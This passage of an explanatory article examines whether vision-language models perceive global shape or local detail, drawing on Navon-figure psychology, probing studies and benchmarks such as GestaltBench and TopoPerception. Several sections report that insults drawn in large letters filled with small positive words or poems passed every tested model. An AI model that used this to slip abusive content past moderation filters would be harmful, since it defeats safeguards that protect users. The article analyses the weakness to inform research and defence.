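# Whether vision-language models see the whole picture or its parts, and what this means for safety

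## Global form, local detail and how a model takes in an image

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and usually answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read documents and screen uploaded pictures for banned content. Suppose a user shows a VLM a large capital H made of about forty small S's and asks which letter it is. Both "H" and "S" are defensible answers, and a person easily sees both. In many tests, VLMs have reported the small letters and missed the large one. A content filter that did the same would miss a slur spelled in large letters made of smaller ones.

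The H is a global form because it exists only in the arrangement of many parts. Each S is a local detail because it can be read from one small region of the picture viewed alone. Both terms are relative to scale. As *Investigating the effects of continuous theta-burst stimulation over the posterior parietal cortex* points out, a tree is a detail in a mountain landscape but a whole in relation to its leaves. Psychologists call a picture like the H a hierarchical figure, or a Navon figure after David Navon, who made such figures a standard tool. These figures are useful because nothing about an S predicts an H. In ordinary scenes, trees and forests predict each other, as *The forest, the trees, and the leaves across adulthood* notes, so a correct answer about one level may be a guess from the other.

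The gap between models and people is still wide. *GestaltBench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven VLMs on images whose target (a word, an animal or a face) emerges only when the viewer assembles scattered or disguised cues. The models named the target 18.68% of the time on average across twelve kinds of task, and the best model reached 29.69%. Seven people scored 66.43% on a sample of the same items. The models averaged 78.39% on ordinary animal photographs, so they can recognise things in general. Part of the shortfall may be missing knowledge, because some tasks also require the viewer to know the Chinese idiom fused into a single character or recognise the person in an abstract portrait.

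### Three contrasts under one pair of words

Researchers use "global" and "local" to contrast whole with part, low with high spatial frequency, and arrangement with texture. These contrasts coincide in the simplest pictures, which is why people treat them as the same.

Spatial frequency is how quickly light and dark alternate across an image. Sharp edges have high frequencies, soft shading has low ones, and blurring removes the high frequencies first. If a large H made of small black S's on a white page is blurred, the S's disappear but a grey H remains, so the low frequencies carry the whole in this image and the high frequencies carry the parts. Experiments also link spatial frequency to how people perceive wholes and parts. *Lost in the Forest, Stuck in the Trees* recounts an experiment in which people adapted to low frequencies became better at detecting global figures, and people adapted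 to high frequencies became better at detecting local ones. Brand and Johnson (2014), in *Attention to local and global levels of hierarchical Navon figures*, used hybrid images, which combine the coarse content of one scene with the fine content of another. Observers could use either scene to classify the hybrids but overwhelmingly used the coarse one, and did so faster after a task that directed their attention to large letters.

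The H can keep its global form without any low-frequency trace. If the S's are white with black edges on a mid-grey page, each one averages out to the grey around it. Blurring then erases the H along with the S's, yet anyone looking at the sharp picture still reads an H. A model could therefore be good at coarse shading and bad at assembling parts, or the reverse. People's habits show a similar separation. The main result of *Lost in the Forest* is that a person's standing preference for wholes or parts persists after exposure to low or high frequencies.

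Texture is a surface pattern, such as fur or brickwork, that is visible in almost any patch of the surface. Some image classifiers rely on it more than on outline. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) isolates the effect of arrangement with 72 pairs of images. The two images in each pair use the same local pieces, arranged differently to depict two different animals, so a classifier cannot tell them apart by texture. To provide a human baseline, participants saw each image for three quarters of a second, then a burst of visual noise, and chose which of nine animals the image showed.

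A model can pass some tests of shape using local detail, without taking in the global form. *TopoPerception* (Zhou, Zheng and Zhao, 2025) gives the example of telling a circle from a square. A short stretch of edge is enough, because it is curved on a circle and straight or cornered on a square.

### From pixels to an answer

*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) fully describes the open model LLaVA-1.5. The model is old and small by current standards, but its layout is simple and many later VLMs share it. A vision encoder turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers), a projection converts those vectors into the language model's format, and the language model produces the answer.

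Software resizes the image before the encoder processes it. The encoder in LLaVA-1.5 accepts squares of 336 by 336 pixels, so if a photograph is 4,000 pixels wide, a letter 100 pixels tall shrinks to about 8. Zhou and colleagues warn that resizing, padding and cutting can distort the layout of a picture, and stretching a wide image into a square certainly does. But shrinking alone harms small parts far more than large forms, so low resolution is a poor explanation when a model reads the small S's but misses the large H they form.

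Next the encoder cuts the image into patches, small squares that it takes as its units of input. This is the design of the Vision Transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, adapted from language models by treating patches as though they were words. An image of height H and width W, cut into patches P pixels on a side, gives

N = HW / P²

patches. For a 336-pixel square and 14-pixel patches that is 24 rows of 24, or 576. Each patch holds 14 × 14 pixels in three colours, 588 numbers in all, and a single linear map turns them into a vector of 1,024 numbers. The encoder then adds a second vector that stands for the patch's position. At the start of training these position vectors carry no information about the layout of the grid, and the network has to learn every spatial relation from examples. It does learn the grid: Houlsby and Weissenborn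 (2020), in *Transformers for Image Recognition at Scale*, found that after training each position vector most resembled the others in its own row and column.

Now put the large letter on this grid, with each small S exactly filling one patch. An H with two columns of 15 S's and a crossbar of 9 takes up 39 patches and leaves 537 blank. A large T with a bar of 19 and a stem of 20 also takes 39 and leaves 537. The two pictures contain the same patches in the same numbers. Before the position vectors come in, all 39 S-patches have identical vectors, and no inspection of them one at a time, however careful, could tell the H from the T. The difference lies entirely in which positions are filled, that is, in relations between patches. (If each S covered four patches, the S too would exist only in relations, though in much shorter ones. The patch is a unit of the machine and need not match a unit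 of the picture.)

Attention is the operation that can pick up such relations. In each layer of the encoder, every patch's vector takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the patches, and the network computes new weights for each image. With 576 patches, each attention operation uses 331,776 weights, and a Vision Transformer of this size runs 16 of these operations in parallel in each of its 24 layers. Houlsby and Weissenborn measured the distance between interacting patches and found both short-range and long-range attention in the lower layers, but only long-range attention in the higher layers. Convolutional networks, the older standard, have only local features in their lower layers. A Vision Transformer's architecture therefore allows it to represent the H, but whether it does depends on what training led it to learn.

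The projection comes next, and its design varies by model. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared three models in *Lost in Embeddings*. LLaVA passes each of the 576 vectors through a small two-layer network and keeps all of them. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, merges every four neighbouring vectors into one, which leaves 144. Idefics2, from the company Hugging Face, condenses the whole image into 64 vectors.

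The language model receives these vectors as if they were words, followed by the words of the question. Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues (2026) point out in *Encoded but Unused* that in most current VLMs the image vectors take no account of the question, because the image comes first and each position in the sequence can draw only on earlier positions. Asking such a model to "look at the overall shape" can therefore change how it uses the image vectors, but not the vectors themselves.

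For large images, a high-resolution variant called LLaVA-1.5-HD divides the picture into tiles and encodes each one separately. It also adds the vectors of a shrunken copy of the whole picture to supply global context. When an H spans several tiles, the encoder can relate its parts to one another only in the shrunken copy, and the language model has to put together the pieces from the separate tiles.

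### What training on captions rewards

LLaVA-1.5 takes its encoder from CLIP, a system that Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained at OpenAI on 400 million images paired with text from the internet. CLIP does not learn to write captions. It learns to match them. One network turns images into vectors and another does the same for captions. For a batch of N pairs, training compares every image with every caption and computes a similarity s between them. The probability that image i goes with its own caption is

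exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ),

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch and τ is a scaling factor that the system also learns. Training raises this probability for every image, and the mirror-image probability for every caption. The name for this is contrastive training, since the right caption has to win against wrong ones. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so each caption had 32,767 rivals.

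A model learning to match an image to its caption among rivals can nearly always succeed by identifying the conspicuous objects. For a photograph of a dog under a table, almost none of the rival captions will mention both a dog and a table, and one that differs only in saying "on" instead of "under" will be very rare. Trott, in *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, takes this argument from a study of spatial relations, which also found prepositions in only about 0.2% of captions. The best VLM in that study chose the right relation in 47.8% of cases, where guessing gives 25% and people scored 100%. Those were small models, and current ones do better on many such tasks. Trott also describes an experiment on a LLaVA model in which researchers shuffled the encoder's position vectors and performance barely fell. The benchmarks in that experiment evidently seldom required the model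 to know where anything was, as recognising a large H made of small S's would.

Global form is at a further disadvantage because much of it is hard to put into words, as Zhou and colleagues stress. Few people who post a picture online describe how its contours connect, so an encoder trained to match images to captions can discard that structure without doing worse in training.

It is less clear how far this applies beyond CLIP. LLaVA keeps its CLIP encoder frozen while the rest of the model trains, so the encoder never learns what CLIP's training missed. Qwen2.5-VL's developers kept training the encoder together with the language model, on tasks that require more than matching images with text. An incentive to ignore structure also does not prove that a network ignored it, so this has to be measured.

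### Four places where the H can go missing

When a VLM answers "S" and never mentions the H, the answer alone does not show why. The encoder may never have represented the H, the projection may have dropped it, or the language model may not have used it. Or the model may have been able to report the H but answered with the more salient S. Each explanation would need a different fix, and the experiments on mazes, textures, illusions and hidden words are largely meant to tell them apart.

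The encoder represents the H in a useful sense if a later stage could read off the letter without redoing the visual processing. In a weaker sense it always represents the H, because its first layer holds the position of every S. Researchers test for the useful sense with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal vectors. For the H, they would freeze the encoder, run many hierarchical figures through it, and train the probe to predict the large letter from the resulting vectors. They would then test the probe on new figures, preferably with small letters that were not in the training figures. They use a simple classifier because a powerful one might work out the letter by itself, and its success would be wrongly attributed to the encoder.

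Probe results depend heavily on how researchers split the data. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) probes the encoders of six VLMs for small changes to images, and always keeps both versions of an image on the same side of the split between training and test. On this split, a non-linear probe gained at most 0.02 over a linear one, which suggests that the information was already in a simple form. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) fits probes at every layer of both the encoder and the language model to recover the coordinates of points in a chart, and tests them on combinations of coordinates absent from the training images. Probing both components helps distinguish charts that the encoder failed to represent from charts whose content the language model failed to extract.

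A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) averages the vectors of all patches before probing, and cautions that a result near chance shows that this kind of probe recovers little information, not necessarily that the information is absent. For example, the average over all 576 patches at the encoder's input is exactly the same for the H and the T, since both contain the same patches and every position vector enters the sum either way. A probe on averages can tell them apart only if attention has since encoded the arrangement in the vectors.

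Li and colleagues compared each image's nearest neighbours, the images with the most similar vectors, before and after the projection. Across their experiments, 40 to 60% of the neighbours changed, and in Qwen2.5-VL nearly 90% did. Yet Qwen improved in a test of finding other photographs of the same bird species. A correct match appeared among its top five results 11.74% of the time before the projection and 26.44% after it. For LLaVA, the figure fell from 21.82% to 17.22%. A change in neighbours therefore does not prove that the projection loses information. To demonstrate a loss, a study has to show that some information can be read from the vectors before the projection but not after it.

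There is stronger evidence that the language model limits performance. Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in plain sight*, compared VLMs with a direct readout of their own encoders on tasks such as judging depth and matching points between images. The VLMs did far worse, often close to chance, although the visual information remained accessible throughout the model. Fine-tuning the language model helped more than fine-tuning the encoder or the projection. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) reports a slightly different result for outlining objects, with the information building up through the first two thirds of the language model's layers and then dropping steeply. The late drop may be harmless if the model has already copied what it needs to the question's token positions. Trott describes an experiment in which blocking that transfer hurt performance mainly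 in early layers.

Veikherman and colleagues asked two VLMs about the colour, material or shape of objects in some 6,000 photographs. For each wrong answer, they used probes to check whether the right one was present in the image vectors. They estimate that it was present but unused in 84.4% of LLaVA-1.6's errors and 70.0% of Qwen2.5-VL's. Since a probe can succeed by luck or through a spurious cue, they also added noise to the objects, measured how often the probe then failed, and derived lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. Increasing the language model's attention to the right part of the image corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probe had found the evidence and 12% of those where it had not, which supports the view that the models often failed to use evidence they held. Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, likewise improved accuracy in four families of VLM, without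 retraining, by highlighting evidence that the models already held.

This evidence does not settle the question for global form, because the colour of a traffic light and, mostly, the material of a table are local details. Training on captions should lead an encoder to represent both. It is much less likely to lead the encoder to represent a letter formed only by the placement of 39 identical patches, so a failure to read such a letter could be due more to the encoder.

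A model that answers "S" when shown a large H made of small S's may still have registered the H. To check, the experimenter can ask directly which large letter the small ones form. If the answer changes to "H", the large letter's shape had reached the language model. But the question also gives a hint, so the experimenter needs a control picture with the same S's scattered at random, to see whether the model reports a large letter there too. A model may also favour certain answers whatever the image contains. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026), a study of how VLMs compare images, corrects for such preferences before counting anything as a failure, because a gap that disappears after the correction is not evidence of a deeper fault. *GestaltBench* makes no such correction. It gives every model the same open-ended prompt, and a model that describes only the carrier scene, the ordinary picture in which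 a word is hidden, scores zero even if it could have read the word.

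## Large figures made of small elements

David Navon made the question "which letter is this?" unambiguous by telling people in advance which level to report. In the version of his 1977 task that psychologists mostly use today, a person reports only the large letter in one block of trials and only the small ones in another, as fast as possible. *Navon letters and composite faces* describes a compact version in which 36 people saw four figures, each a large H or S built from 18 small letters. Two figures were congruent, with the same letter at both levels (an H of H's, an S of S's), and two were incongruent (an H of S's, an S of H's). In an incongruent figure, the letter at the level the person is supposed to ignore is the wrong answer.

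Navon found that people identified the large letter faster than the small ones, an effect psychologists call global precedence. A conflicting large letter also slowed people's reports of the small letters, while conflicting small letters had little effect on reports of the large one. Later work has qualified both findings. The advantage of the large letter can reverse in older people, according to *Computerized Open-Source Navon Test (COSNaT)*, and it varies with the size of the figure and its position in the visual field. *Global and Local Visual Processing* (2023) again found faster responses to the large shape, but interference was not significantly stronger in one direction than in the other.

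A bias score is a subtraction. If T is a person's mean response time in one kind of trial, then

precedence = T(small, congruent) − T(large, congruent)

interference from the large letter = T(small, incongruent) − T(small, congruent)

interference from the small letters = T(large, incongruent) − T(large, congruent).

Suppose someone takes 510 milliseconds to respond to the small letters and 480 to respond to the large one on congruent figures, and 570 and 500 on incongruent figures. Precedence is the difference on congruent figures, 30 milliseconds. A conflicting large letter slows responses to the small letters by 60 milliseconds, and conflicting small letters slow responses to the large one by 20, so the interference is biased towards the large letter by 40. An experimenter who used only incongruent figures would measure 570 − 500 = 70 milliseconds, which is the sum of precedence and the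 interference bias, and could not separate the two.

Many experimenters take this shortcut. *Understanding Navon* (Schweigkofler, Stuit and colleagues, 2025) collected data from 18 studies that had used both kinds of figure, and found that the shortcut does harm because precedence and interference are different biases. People with a larger precedence score did not have a larger interference bias (the correlation was −0.14). The interference scores were also very noisy. The correlation between two halves of each person's trials was 0.22 for interference from the large letter and 0.09 for interference from the small ones, while precedence was much more stable. The two kinds of interference tended to be about equal when the small letters were few, large and widely spaced.

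In a second paper with the main title *Understanding Navon*, Schweigkofler, Stuit and colleagues (2026) compared Navon's task with one devised by Ruth Kimchi and Stephen Palmer. In the Kimchi-Palmer task, a person sees a figure such as a triangle made of squares and chooses which of two other figures resembles it more. One shares its overall shape and the other shares its elements, so neither choice is wrong. Seventy-five people did both tasks twice, a week apart. The preference score was fairly stable over the week (a correlation of about 0.7), and the Navon score was less stable (about 0.4). The two scores were essentially uncorrelated in the first session and negatively correlated in the second. Someone who prefers the overall shape in one task is therefore no more likely to be quick at large letters in the other.

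### Testing a system that gives answers and not response times

The time a VLM takes to reply is a poor measure of perception because it depends on server load and the length of the reply. The same subtractions work on accuracy, with the sign reversed because higher accuracy is better. Psychologists seldom rely on accuracy because people are nearly always right. Models make plenty of mistakes, so accuracy is more useful for them, though their scores have to be interpreted differently.

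A model that reports the small letter whatever the question scores 100% on both kinds of figure when asked about the small letters. When asked about the large letter, it scores 100% on congruent figures and 0% on incongruent ones. The formula then gives 100 points of interference from the small letters, the highest possible. But the model may have no access to the large letter at all, in which case the small letters aren't distracting it from the large one. The formula assumes that the viewer can see both levels. That is a safe assumption with healthy adults, but with a model the experimenter has to show it first, for instance with large letters built from plain blocks.

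The Kimchi-Palmer task may suit models better than Navon's. It is scored mainly on choices, and the 2026 version also includes trials in which only one of the two options matches the first figure, and only on one level. Those trials would show whether a model can use each level, and its choices in the main trials would then show which level it favours. Since the two tasks give conflicting results in people, a tester would need to run both, with elements of several sizes and spacings, before concluding that a model has a general bias.

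The wording of the request also affects accuracy. Teker, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision–Language Models*, gave VLMs the Stroop task, in which a colour word appears in ink of another colour. Qwen2-VL's accuracy at naming the ink ranged from 24% to 97% depending on how they phrased the request. CLIP picked the right ink about 20% of the time with real colour words in conflicting ink, but about 78% of the time when scrambled letters replaced the word, so it could register the colour and the word was overriding it. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) also used accuracy to measure conflict, and found that it fell from 0.852 on congruent items to 0.567 on incongruent ones.

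Neither experiment used hierarchical figures. Researchers have tested the image classifiers that preceded VLMs on such figures, and the results fit a bias towards parts. In *Global-Local Processing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), two standard classifiers identified the small shapes in Navon figures better than the large ones. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) describes a set of 3,250 letter figures that excludes figures with the same letter at both levels. Researchers can therefore use the set to measure which level a model favours when the letters differ, but not to separate precedence from interference.

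### Large words filled with small text

Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2025), in *Text Speaks Louder than Vision*, tested five VLMs on a task much like the Navon task, but without congruent trials. They drew 100 negative words, including insults, in large letters. Each word had seven versions, with its strokes filled with a different kind of element in each: solid blocks, symbols such as $ and @, digits, capital letters, positive words, positive emojis, or lines from a hopeful poem. They asked each model whether the tone of the picture was positive, negative or neutral, and why. Only the large word was negative, so they counted the answer "negative" as evidence that the model had read it.

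GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored 100% when the large words were made of blocks or symbols, 60% with digits, 4% with letters, and 0% with positive words or poems. It labelled 80% of the pictures made of positive words as positive. By a standard measure, the large words' structural similarity to the plain word was nearly the same for symbols, digits, letters and poems. Wang and colleagues conclude that VLMs give text priority over visual form, and for GPT-4o the evidence is good. It could read the large words when the elements meant nothing, and it read them less accurately as the elements became more readable. When the researchers shrank the poem-filled pictures until people struggled to read the small text, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 0 to 90%.

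That account fits the other four models less well. They scored between 30 and 84% with solid blocks but 0% with symbols, even though symbols carry no message that could compete with an insult. Either these models treat any typed character as text, or they have trouble joining separate marks into strokes. Psychologists studying people have used # and X as neutral elements in Navon figures, but Schweigkofler and colleagues suspect that such symbols interfere much as letters do.

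Emojis are another awkward case because they have a clear positive meaning, yet GPT-4o scored 88% with them and the Qwen model 92%. Wang and colleagues suggest that models process emojis as part of the picture rather than as text. They cite response times that were 35% longer, which is weak evidence, for the reason given earlier.

The design also had no congruent trials, and every large word was negative, so a model that always answered "negative" would have scored 100%. The models' short explanations are some evidence that they weren't doing this, since correct answers usually named the large word or called it vulgar, while wrong ones mentioned only the characters. Telling GPT-4o not to read any text changed nothing, but three worked examples raised its score with letters from 4% to 40%. Its score with positive words stayed at 0%. All five models scored 0% with positive words, so a filter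 relying on any of them would have missed an insult spelled out in compliments. Their makers have since released newer models, some of which appear in *GestaltBench*.

### Twelve tasks with very different results

*GestaltBench*, from November 2026, contains 3,613 images, of which 800 are ordinary animal photographs and 2,813 are for its twelve tasks. The eleven models averaged 18.68% overall and the seven people averaged 66.43%, though scores varied widely from task to task.

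| What the viewer has to recognise | Images | Models, lowest to highest (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal drawn as a grid of text symbols | 321 | 0–47.35 | 68.57 |
| Animal in sparse black-white contours | 306 | 53.59–88.24 | 71.43 |
| Figure in a plate of coloured dots | 117 | 3.42–46.55 | 65.71 |
| Phrase split between letters and their shadow | 200 | 8.00–78.50 | 77.14 |
| Chinese text with strokes covered | 105 | 0–78.10 | 62.86 |
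| Chinese idiom fused into one character, easier | 99 | 0–1.01 | 62.86 |
| Chinese idiom fused into one character, harder | 39 | 0–7.69 | 42.86 |
| Mirrored text | 214 | 0–78.50 | 37.14 |
| Person in an abstract portrait | 328 | 0–7.93 | 57.14 |
| Word hidden in a scene | 394 | 1.27–8.38 | 82.86 |
| Phrase hidden in a scene | 114 | 0–17.54 | 88.57 |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 576 | 0.69–5.03 | 80.00 |

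The best model beat the average person on four of the twelve tasks: contours, covered strokes, shadow phrases and mirrored text. Three of those four are reading tasks. No model came close to the average person on the three kinds of image hidden in a scene. The models' rankings also varied from task to task. GLM-5V-Turbo, from the Chinese company Z.AI, ranked first overall but recognised none of the animals in the symbol grids. Pu and colleagues ranked all eleven models on each task and found an average correlation of only 0.164 between pairs of rankings. Tied scores near zero and the small number of models make that figure rough, but it gives little support to the idea that these tasks draw on a single ability to see wholes.

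### The same animals as symbols and as contours

The two animal tasks in the table come closest to a controlled comparison. Pu and colleagues converted each of the 800 photographs twice. For the symbol grids, software replaced light and dark areas with typed characters of matching density. For the contours, it turned the photograph pure black and white and then deleted parts of it, leaving scattered fragments. Both versions lose the colour and most of the fur, and no single character or fragment shows a whole animal.

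People found the two versions about equally hard, scoring 68.57% on one and 71.43% on the other, a difference of one answer out of 35. The models averaged 14.47% on the symbol grids and 76.56% on the contours. Their lowest score on the contours, 53.59%, was higher than their highest on the symbol grids, 47.35%.

VLMs do not seem to be blind to shape in general, because they named animals from contours about as accurately as from the original photographs, where they averaged 78.39%. The contours had no colour or shading, so a model that depended on surface texture would have had little to use. Six of the eleven models scored higher on the contours than on the photographs. This is less surprising given that annotators had discarded about 60% of the contour images, including the badly distorted ones, while the models were tested on all 800 photographs.

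Good contour scores do not prove that the models assemble a whole animal. Turning a photograph into black and white preserves stripes and patches. Pandas, tigers, giraffes, leopards, zebras and skunks make up 280 of the 800 source photographs, and a fragment of a zebra's flank may be enough to identify it. Horns, trunks and ears are also local details. *MindSet* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers cut animal and object silhouettes in two, flipped one half and rejoined them, which kept most local features but ruined the overall shape. People recognised far fewer of the altered silhouettes, while earlier neural networks did about as well as on the originals. The *GestaltBench* scores do not show whether the VLMs would resemble the people or the networks, but rearranging the contour fragments would be a good test.

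The comparison does show that the kind of element matters a great deal. Pu and colleagues suggest that contours make the shape easier to isolate, whereas a symbol grid conveys it only through the density of characters. Another possible explanation, based on the results with symbol-filled words, is that typed characters prompt a model to read. Both explanations could be true, and the comparison cannot separate them because the symbol grids differ from the contours in both respects. The grids and contours may also show different animals, since annotators kept 321 of one and 306 of the other and the two selections need not overlap.

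### Why GPT-5.5 fell to almost nothing

GPT-4o recognised 152 of the 321 animals in the symbol grids, and GPT-5.1 recognised 143. GPT-5.5, the newest of the three OpenAI models tested, recognised 3.

GPT-5.5 could still recognise animals in the photographs, scoring 79.88%, slightly above GPT-4o's 79.38%. It could also still use shape. On contours it scored 72.88%, down from GPT-5.1's 85.29%, a real decline but far smaller than the fall from 44.55% to 0.93%. A technical failure might explain that fall. The researchers capped replies at 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and counted failed requests as wrong, so a model that reasoned at length might have run out of room. But they also measured how closely each model's description of a symbol grid matched its own description of the original photograph, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-5.5 averaged 0.283, against 0.359 for GPT-4o. Blank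 replies would have pulled the score towards zero, so most of its replies must have had some content.

Perhaps newer models take in finer detail and so read the characters that older ones blurred into shading. Several results are consistent with this. GPT-4o did better on text-filled words when Wang and colleagues shrank the images. LLaVA-Next-110B, an open model from 2024 that ranked second to last overall, recognised 36.45% of the animals in the symbol grids, while the newer Qwen3.7-Plus and Gemini-3.5-Flash recognised none. Current models are also good at reading grids of characters. *Can Vision-Language Models See Squares?* (Levental, 2026) tested how well three VLMs could transcribe 15-by-15 grids. Claude Opus and ChatGPT 5.2 got about 91% of the cells right when the cells were marked with full stops and # signs, and did worse when the filled cells were plain squares.

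Other results do not fit this pattern. GLM-5V-Turbo described a cow drawn in symbols as a portrait of a person with long hair. It detected the characters but grouped the dense areas into the wrong overall shape. Newer models have not shifted uniformly towards small elements either. Between Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash, the score on symbol grids fell from 4.67% to 0, but the score on plates of coloured dots rose from 5.13% to 39.32%. In the OpenAI models, the score on dot plates also fell, from 46.55% for GPT-5.1 to 26.72% for GPT-5.5.

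Testing GPT-5.5 on the same animals drawn in plain blocks of matching density would help explain the drop. If it recognised them, that would suggest the problem lay in reading the characters, while continued failure would suggest a problem with density itself. Pu and colleagues did not run that test, and they note that comparing Gemini versions does not separate the effects of changes in architecture, training data or serving. The cause of the drop is unknown, but it is a warning for anyone who relies on a VLM to screen images, because an upgrade can remove an ability that nobody was checking while leaving ordinary recognition intact.

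### How far to trust the gap between models and people

Only seven people took the test, and each answered just 60 questions, five per task, so every human score in the table is based on 35 answers. That is enough to establish a gap of 70 points on hidden words, but not to tell whether people are better at contours than at symbol grids.

The selection of images also favoured people. Annotators removed images whose target a person could not recognise, with no equivalent screening for models, and this inflates the overall gap between people and models. A set of images that models solve and people do not would presumably reverse the gap. The screening explains much less of the contrast between symbols and contours, because it kept a similar share of both sets, 40% and 38%.

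A reply that only describes the scene earns no credit, but an animal's name counts wherever it appears in a long reply, so a model that lists several guesses can still get credit. The paper's main text says that the models worked "without task-specific hints", but the prompts listed in the appendix explain how each type of image works and ask for the target. For the symbol grids, the prompt told the model to ignore the individual characters, look at the overall shape as if from a distance, and name the animal. A model that failed after such a prompt is unlikely to have misunderstood the task.

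Pu and colleagues tested the effect of the questions directly by giving three models one of the 60-question forms that people had filled in, with the same wording and scoring. Qwen3.7-Plus got 30.00% right, GLM-5V-Turbo 28.33% and GPT-5.5 18.33%. The two people who filled in that form averaged 66.67%. With 60 questions, the chance selection of items could easily shift a model's score by about six points, but not by the 36 that separate the best model from the people. The wording is therefore unlikely to have caused the gap, though two people are too few to show much about people in general.

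### Using the gap to tell people from bots

Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep out automated accounts, and VLMs have become good at solving the usual ones. Pu and colleagues built a prototype CAPTCHA from images that are hard for models. Each challenge shows nine pictures in a three-by-three grid, two to four of which are correct. To pass, the user must select every picture that contains, say, a hidden zebra, and no others. Random clicking would succeed about once in 511 attempts.

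Seven people and three models tried 16 challenges, made from images outside the benchmark. The people solved 66.07% and the models 20.83%. All ten of the models' successes came on the four contour challenges, where they solved 83.33% and the people 57.14%. On the other twelve challenges, the people solved 69% and the models none. Hidden words separated people from models best, with people solving 96.43%, followed by symbol grids at 78.57%. People solved only 32.14% of the hidden-animal challenges.

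A usable version would drop the contours and probably the hidden animals. It would also have to withstand stronger models, because a bot's operator would choose the one that does best. The three models in the trial, GLM-5V-Turbo, Qwen3.7-Plus and GPT-5.5, had recognised 0%, 0% and 0.93% of the symbol grids in the benchmark, so their failure on that type was predictable. If GPT-4o spotted each hidden animal 47% of the time and never selected a wrong picture, it would solve a challenge with three correct pictures about once in ten attempts, and a bot can keep trying. An attacker could also generate thousands of similar images and train a model on them. Pu and colleagues accept that the prototype needs testing against attackers who adapt, and that any site using it would have to offer an alternative to people with impaired vision.

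## Mazes and contours that no single region can explain

A VLM may identify an animal from its stripes or horns alone, even in the contour images of GestaltBench, so a correct answer does not prove that it has perceived the whole animal. To show that a model perceives global form, a test needs pictures in which no small region favours one answer over another.

Topology offers a way to make such pictures. This branch of mathematics studies the properties of a figure that survive stretching and bending, such as whether it is in one piece and how many holes it has. In November 2025 Zhou and colleagues released TopoPerception, a set of maze-like images that a model has to classify by topological properties.

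### How the mazes work

Each image begins as an n by n grid of points. Software joins them with a uniform spanning tree, a set of links that connects all the points without forming a closed loop, picked at random with every such tree equally likely. Each point becomes a block of 3 by 3 pixels, and the finished image is 4n + 1 pixels wide. At the easiest level, n is 7 and the image is 29 pixels wide, about the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a classic training set for small classifiers. Each further level adds two points per side.

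A 7-by-7 grid has 49 points and 84 pairs of neighbours. A maze that is a spanning tree links 48 of those pairs and leaves gaps between the other 36. If someone erases one link, the maze splits into two pieces, but the new gap looks just like the other 36. A viewer who saw only that part of the picture could not tell whether the gap separated two pieces or two branches of the same piece, joined elsewhere. Adding a link closes a loop, which the viewer also can't see from the link alone. To detect either change, the viewer has to follow the connections, sometimes across the whole image.

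Zhou and colleagues describe the test as free of shortcuts, which is slightly too strong. In any figure made of points and links,

points − links = pieces − loops,

so a model that merely counted links could sometimes tell one piece from two without following any path. That would be a reason to distrust a high score, but no model got one. Memorising the answers would not help either, since even the 7-by-7 grid has about 2 × 10¹⁹ spanning trees.

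The question and its five options are the same for every image. Options B, C and D correspond to the three classes of image, and A and E are never correct. Each level has 300 images, 100 from each class.

### What scores of 12% and 33% mean

A model that picks at random from all five options should get 20% right. A model that ignores the image but always picks B, C or D should get 33.3%, because each of those answers is right for a third of the images. More generally, if a model's answers do not depend on the image at all,

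expected accuracy = (share of answers that are B, C or D) / 3.

The last column of the table inverts this formula, using the scores on the easiest level. With 300 images, the estimates are uncertain by about six to eight percentage points.

| Model | Correct (%) | Implied share of answers B, C or D (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.00 | 66 |
| o4-mini | 19.67 | 59 |
| o3 | 12.00 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 30.00 | 90 |
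| Claude Opus 4 | 24.33 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.33 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.67 | 92 |

OpenAI's o3 got 36 images right. Random guessing would give about 60, with a standard deviation of 7, so 36 is too low to be explained by bad luck. The model must have chosen A or E most of the time, and its recorded answers lean heavily towards A. Because the options were never shuffled, it is unclear whether o3 favoured the letter A or misread every maze in the same way.

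Zhou and colleagues noticed that in each family the models with stronger reasoning scored lower, and they suggest that reasoning in words may distort what a model sees. But their own error analysis shows that each model gave nearly the same mix of answers to all three classes of image, which means that its answers hardly depended on the image. The differences in accuracy therefore reflect how often a model picks an impossible option, not how well it sees. Chance could also easily produce two of the three gaps, since the Claude models differ by 17 images out of 300 and the Gemini models by 8.

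A fairer test would switch reasoning on and off in the same model. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) did this with a spiral-following task. On the most tightly wound spirals, reasoning raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 55.5 percentage points, while most of the other models gained little. So reasoning does not generally harm perception, though it often helps little.

The TopoPerception results show that seven leading models of 2025 could not sort these mazes. Zhou and colleagues report no human score, so the results do not show how far the models fell short of people. They also do not establish that the models failed at *seeing*. People cannot take in a maze at a glance. Psychologists have found that tracing a curve takes serial attention, and that it gets harder as the curve gets longer or its surroundings more cluttered. A model could represent every corridor correctly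 and still fail to work out what connects to what. *TopoBench* (2026) gives some reason to take this possibility seriously. It presents connectivity puzzles to language models as text rather than images, and most of the models do badly even on easy puzzles that people find routine.

### Comparing, jumping and tracing

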